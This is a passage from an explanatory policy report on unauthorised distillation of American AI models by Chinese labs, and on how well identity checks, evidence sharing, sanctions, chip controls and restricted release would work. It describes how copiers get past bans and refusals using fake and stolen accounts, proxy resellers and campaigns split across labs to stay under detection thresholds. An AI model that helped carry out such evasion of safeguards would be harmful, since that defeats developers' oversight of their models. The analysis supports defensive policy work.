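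The US Defense Department wants AI models without usage policies that limit lawful military use, which Maldonado says creates pressure to train around commercial models' refusals. She sees the government distilling a model it has lawfully bought or licensed as entirely different from fraud, but wants Congress to write that distinction into law.

A more awkward objection for the labs is that they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Johnson notes that American AI companies face multiple lawsuits over this from media organisations, artists and other creators. The companies' main defence is fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, especially when the result serves a new purpose. In June 2025 a federal judge in California partly agreed, ruling that fair use covered Anthropic's training on books it had bought but not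 its building a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Fair use doesn't neatly separate the labs from the developers who copy their models. A Chinese developer could also claim fair use for training on Claude's answers, although its case would be weaker if it used them to build a direct competitor. The labs can't rely only on their terms of service either, because many websites also have terms that forbid automated copying. Deception is a better distinction, because posing as thousands of customers to get past a ban is different from reading a public web page. But under a rule based on deception, using pirated books would also be wrong, and anyone could train a model on ChatGPT answers that people had freely posted online.

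## What can proliferation policy achieve if detection is imperfect?

Governments and AI companies can make copying slower and more expensive, but they can't end it while the public can use the models. Every useful answer can help a little in training a copy, so only withholding the model would prevent copying completely. Other measures are worth having if they delay the copying of a capability or limit the harm once it has spread.

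### How much would still get through?

Suppose a defence had blocked 99% of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba between May and July. About 1.5 million would still have got through, nearly twice the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The defence would have had to block about 99.5% to leave Alibaba with fewer than 800,000, and more than 99.999% to leave it with fewer than the 1,000 examples used in *s1*.

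Anthropic hasn't claimed a cut of this kind. Its figure of 90 to 99% counts only reasoning tokens, so the number of exchanges may have fallen much less. But copiers discard many replies, so an exchange is worth less than a finished training sample. Even if Alibaba had kept only one in ten of the remaining 1.5 million exchanges, though, it would have had 150 times as many examples as *s1*.

Blocking new requests also doesn't take back what copiers already have, and the company that collected the answers may not be the only one to benefit. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has built a model this way, others can freely distil that model. A defence that stops most labs may therefore still fail. Anthropic has accused seven labs of new campaigns since February. If its defences had an independent 80% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one lab got through would be

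$$1 - 0.8^7 \approx 0.79$$

The real chances aren't independent, because the labs share proxy services and probably learn the same tricks. Still, if one lab succeeds and publishes its model's parameters, the others can distill from that model, and no American company can monitor them doing it.

The main policy options depend on detection to very different degrees:

| Measure | What it needs from detection | Likely effect | Main cost |
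|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | nothing if the lab checks everyone | makes accounts more expensive | burden on honest customers |
| Sharing evidence | signs that other companies can recognise | exposes campaigns split between companies | mistakes spread too |
| Sanctions | proof of which company is responsible | punishes copiers and may deter them | retaliation by China |
| Chip controls | nothing about distillation, but officials must catch smugglers | limits what labs can do with copied data | also hurts companies that never copied |
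| Restricted release | nothing, but the lab must vet users | keeps the model from most copiers | honest users lose access |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | nothing | reduces harm from any capable model | money and years of work |

### Identity checks

Identity checks make each account more expensive to create, but how much that matters depends on how long the accounts last. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used about 3,500 accounts. If recruits each charged $30 to pass a check, slightly more than sellers charged for iris scans in Qian's Worldcoin example, all the accounts would cost about $105,000, which is trivial for a company of that size.

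But if Anthropic banned every account within two hours, Alibaba would need more than 40,000 new accounts a day, which would cost $1.2 million. The answers would cost only about $60,000 a day, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens. Alibaba would also have to find 40,000 willing people every day. Identity checks and fast bans are therefore much more effective together than separately, though fast bans require good detection.

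Copiers can avoid the check by using someone else's account. According to Anthropic's September report, proxy services often use API keys and logins stolen from legitimate companies. The real customer has already passed the check and may lose access when Anthropic bans the account.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares customer checks in AI with efforts to control spyware. In 2013, dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which restricts exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so when one country tightened its controls, spyware companies moved to another. Resellers of Claude can also move between countries. CNAS scanned the internet for the software that transfer stations use and found it concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore.

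Unlike a spyware company, a reseller can't take its product with it when it moves abroad. It still has to send every request to Anthropic or to a cloud provider that hosts Claude, and either can refuse the request. This advantage disappears once a copier has trained its own model and published the parameters.

Universal checks would inconvenience many people who have done nothing suspicious. Toner told the Senate that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive by restricting how they offer their products. A customer who doesn't want to send Anthropic a passport can download an open Chinese model instead.

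### Sharing evidence

Anthropic argued in February that no company can solve the problem of unwanted distillation alone, because each company sees too little of it. Suppose each lab investigates when 300 accounts use the same template, and a copier splits 600 such accounts equally among three labs. Each lab sees only 200 accounts and does not investigate, although together they could see all 600, twice the threshold.

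Even a model's developer may not see how people use it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the companies whose models it hosts. CNAS says this promise may prevent developers from seeing signs of distillation. Aggregators such as OpenRouter know who their customers are but have no obligation to tell the developers. Copiers can also run free routing software on their own servers, so the developer has no intermediary to ask about them.

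Antitrust law is one obstacle to sharing because it makes companies' lawyers cautious. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) proposes a narrow exemption for such sharing. In July 2026, when Sokhansanj was writing, the existing exemption for cybersecurity was due to expire on 30 September.

Privacy law is a separate obstacle. The Stored Communications Act restricts what American providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. An exception allows disclosure to protect a provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether this covers sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashes of prompts.

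A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Two companies with the same prompt get the same code, so they can discover the match without showing each other what the customer wrote. CNAS models its proposal on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material to remove it quickly. Sharing hashes would work well for the fixed instruction that Alibaba allegedly added to its requests, if companies hashed the instruction separately from the question that followed. It would work less well for rewritten prompts, because changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash. Other kinds of hash give similar codes to similar texts, but they would also match more innocent customers with one another.

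The forum would also need to include the developers whose models are being distilled. CNAS suggests building it on the Frontier Model Forum, which in June did not include xAI, the developer of Grok. US agencies have since listed Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled.

A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees this coordination as a sign of American unease about China's AI progress, especially its open-source models. That may be part of the motive, but companies have reason to look for stolen cards and fake accounts wherever they come from. Evidence of a fake account network also helps companies find scammers and hackers, so sharing it is useful even if distillation matters less than the labs say. This makes sharing evidence one of the safer options, provided each company investigates a shared warning before banning anyone.

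### Sanctions on named companies

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said distillation was "definitely a technical issue" when asked whether it was a technical or a policy problem, according to Axios. Just Security argues that technical defences can't solve it because they don't change the copier's incentives. A lab that Anthropic catches loses some accounts but keeps the data, so it risks very little for what may be a large gain.

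Sanctions could change that even if the government catches only some copiers. A company that cares only about money should be deterred if

$$pL > B$$

where $p$ is the chance that the government identifies and punishes it, $L$ is what the punishment would cost it, and $B$ is what it expects to gain by copying. If a lab expects to gain $50 million and has a one in five chance of punishment, the penalty has to cost it more than $250 million. A government can therefore make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. But a company that it wrongly accuses suffers the whole penalty, so heavier penalties also require better evidence of who was responsible.

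Just Security proposes three stages, each with conditions for easing the pressure:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.
2. The President uses emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from supplying these labs with computing power for training. The government also freezes the property of proxy operators and of individuals directly involved in the campaigns.
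3. If the labs continue, the President freezes their property too.

CNAS would also increase pressure gradually, but use emergency powers against the resellers first, while cutting the labs off from American computing and AI services. To sanction a reseller, officials need to show that it sold false credentials or carried distillation traffic, which is easier than showing who ordered the campaign. But resellers are hard to reach, and others can easily take their place. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a service that resold stolen OpenAI credentials, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

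According to Just Security, the evidence from February 2026 appears to meet the low legal threshold for the Entity List. Persuading other governments to cooperate is harder, especially after the errors in the September advisory. Toner recommends using the FBI and intelligence agencies to look for emails or memos that set out plans for a campaign. Such documents would connect a company's managers to the traffic, which account records can't do.

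Listing a company may also do little to stop it from copying. CNAS noted in June that the Commerce Department did not treat API access to a model as something the list could control. Anthropic already bans the Chinese labs, and a lab that uses false names to get past that ban can use them to get past another. Any punishment has to come from other losses, such as chips, foreign customers or access to banks. Just Security cites research showing that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

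Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it allegedly began its distillation campaign, which should worry supporters of sanctions. The US government had listed it for helping to modernise China's military, so not distilling Claude wouldn't have got it removed. A penalty can deter distillation only if a company can avoid or end the penalty by not distilling, so the conditions in Just Security's plan matter as much as the sanctions.

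Uren doubts that the United States has enough leverage. He expects the grey market to adapt to anything short of a complete ban because there is too much money to be made. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans among its normal operating expenses. Uren is probably right that programmers in China will continue to get access to Claude. But resellers can keep serving them and still struggle to deliver millions of exchanges a day to one lab. If bans and sanctions raise the resellers' costs, bulk buyers will have to pay more, while a programmer with a few questions may hardly notice. The trade in logs weakens this argument, because a lab can buy the programmers' conversations without sending any requests.

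Sanctions could also hurt the United States. American AI companies sell little in China, so Just Security expects Beijing to retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals instead. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so these restrictions would leave its manufacturers short of materials. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions are better at punishing foreign companies than at stopping distillation. That seems right for a single listing, though a credible threat to freeze a company's property has not been tried.

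### Chip controls

Chip controls don't depend on detecting distillation. If a lab has too few chips to train a competitive model, it matters less whether anyone noticed where its data came from. But people disagree about whether distillation makes these controls more or less useful.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls on chips more useful. It says that people have wrongly treated Chinese AI progress as evidence that the controls don't work, when much of that progress depended on copying American models. It adds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think tank memo, repeats the point about chips but cites Anthropic for it.

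The claim about chips needs qualifying, because Anthropic's chips produce the answers and sending the requests takes very little computing power. Training on the answers takes more, but still not much by the standards of a large lab. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, mostly on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At the same rate, one pass through Alibaba's estimated 300 billion tokens would take about 57,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in less than three days.

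Chip controls affect the other stages of the work more than the copying. A lab needs a great deal of computing power to pretrain the student, run reinforcement learning after the copying, and serve customers. CNAS makes roughly this argument. Copied answers are worth less to a lab that lacks the computing power for these stages.

Just Security argues the opposite, that distillation undercuts export controls on chips. The controls are meant to preserve an American advantage in computing power. By one estimate, the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI capacity and China has 14%. A lab that collects Claude's answers benefits from American computing power without importing the chips.

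Each argument is correct about a different part of the process. Distillation replaces the computing power a lab would have used to produce training data, but not the computing power it needs to build and run a model. Tighter chip controls therefore make copying more attractive while limiting how much a lab can do with the results. The two policies work better together. In a follow-up memo, IAPS criticised the White House for not connecting them in its April memorandum.

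Officials also have to detect smuggling, and their detection is imperfect. A senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Just Security. The US government has allowed some chip sales to China as well. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that selling H200 chips to China helps Chinese AI companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term.

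Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware won't by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but they can still be useful even if they only slow China down. A stronger objection is that they affect every Chinese developer, including those that have never copied anyone, and can't reward a lab for closing its fake accounts, as a well-designed sanction could.

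### Restricted release

A copier can't train on the outputs of a model it has no way to use. In September, Anthropic said that every distillation campaign it had found since February targeted models that anyone could buy access to. It had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but a stranger or a sudden burst of traffic is much easier to spot among a small number of known customers.

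Restricting a model can also give defenders more time. Suppose a copier needs four months to reproduce a hacking skill after it gets access, and the developer gives only security teams access for the first two months. The security teams have six months to fix flaws. They gain less if the copier can develop the skill without the model, or if another company sells a similar one. Zhipu moved to less protected models when Fable refused its requests, so a single cautious developer may achieve little. An agreement between labs to hold back their best models would raise much harder antitrust questions than sharing a list of fake accounts.

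Releasing a model only to approved organisations has a serious drawback because everyone else, not just copiers, has to wait. Small companies, universities and most foreign governments would work with weaker tools in the meantime. The lab would also give up revenue, so it has a reason to restrict only models with unusually dangerous skills. It can withhold one skill and sell the rest, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable's cyber safeguards, but refusals in one subject don't stop a copier from learning general reasoning.

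Withholding a model also doesn't protect it from theft. Toner told the Senate that someone who steals a model's parameters gets all of its abilities. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. Shortly before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. She warned that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they draw staff and money away from defending against such threats. A lab that responds to copying by keeping its best models private will have more to lose from a break-in.

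Private models are also harder for the public to assess. Toner wants developers to report the results of dangerous-capability tests and how far they use AI to automate their own research. She argues that they shouldn't use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold this. Competitors can learn little from test results about how to build a model, so a lab can restrict access to a model and still publish what the model can do.

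### The benefits of diffusion

Slowing the spread of AI also holds back people who would have used it well. Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation helps prevent a few companies with vast computing power and user data from dominating AI. Those companies benefited from open-source software and published research, and trained their models on other people's writing. He thinks power would become even more concentrated if they could learn from everyone while the law stopped anyone from learning from their models. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and that xAI had done so to some extent with OpenAI's. A broad ban would therefore apply to American developers too.

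Competition has already made access cheaper, and Axios reports that American companies are increasingly choosing less expensive models such as Moonshot's Kimi. Open-weight models also allow closer scrutiny. Outsiders who study Claude depend on what Anthropic lets them see, whereas a researcher with an open-weight model can read its reasoning, run it without the developer's filters and repeat someone else's test on exactly the same version.

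These are strong arguments for open models but weaker ones for using fake accounts. Developers can distil open models or get permission, and Meta and Amazon have released open-weight models without anyone accusing them of secretly copying Claude. Just Security adds that American labs have to recover billions of dollars of investment from customers. If competitors can give away the capabilities this investment produced, the labs may invest less or keep more models private. On this view, a copied model is cheap partly because its developer saved money at someone else's expense. Nobody has shown how much was saved this way, because nobody knows how much the copied answers contributed.

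The benefits of diffusion also depend on what a model can do. A free model that fixes ordinary code helps far more people than it harms, while one that reliably writes working exploits may not. Even if most diffusion is good, developers and governments can't recall a published model after discovering that its spread is harmful.

Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study whether distillation improves dangerous skills, and whether existing open models already offer the same help, before the government adopts stronger measures. But CNAS argues that policymakers can't wait for complete information because the gains from each new copied model are permanent. Policymakers don't need the same evidence for every measure. The government can change its guidance if companies share too much information, and companies can restore wrongly banned accounts. A trade conflict with China would be much harder to reverse,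 so sanctions should require stronger evidence. The study Sokhansanj proposes would cost little compared with the damage from a policy that is too strict or too weak.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Better defences against hackers and disease help no matter where a dangerous model came from. It could have been distilled, stolen, built independently by a Chinese lab, or published by an American company that underestimated its danger.

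In cybersecurity, a head start in finding flaws protects nobody until people install the fixes. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. Suppose half of the vulnerable computers receive a fix every $h$ months. After $t$ months, the share still exposed is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

If $h$ is two months, 25% of computers are still exposed after four months and 12.5% after six, so delaying the attackers' model by two months halves the number they can break into. If $h$ is a year, as it might be for old hospital equipment, the same delay lowers the share only from 79% to 71%. Delaying a copy therefore helps much more when defenders work quickly. Governments could pay for faster repairs to old software in hospitals and power grids, whatever they decide about distillation.

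Biological defences take longer to build than software defences. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and refuse dangerous sequences, and health services can get better at spotting outbreaks and producing vaccines. But a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, while a software company can send out a fix worldwide in a day. A few extra months' notice is therefore less useful against biological threats, which strengthens the case for withholding dangerous biological skills from public models instead of relying on a head start.

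Neither kind of preparation helps people a government monitors with AI. SCSP finds documented use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models by Chinese state bodies or in state research, and indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. A police force that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't need to break into anything. Chip controls might limit how many people the force can monitor, but better detection of distillation won't affect it once the model is public.
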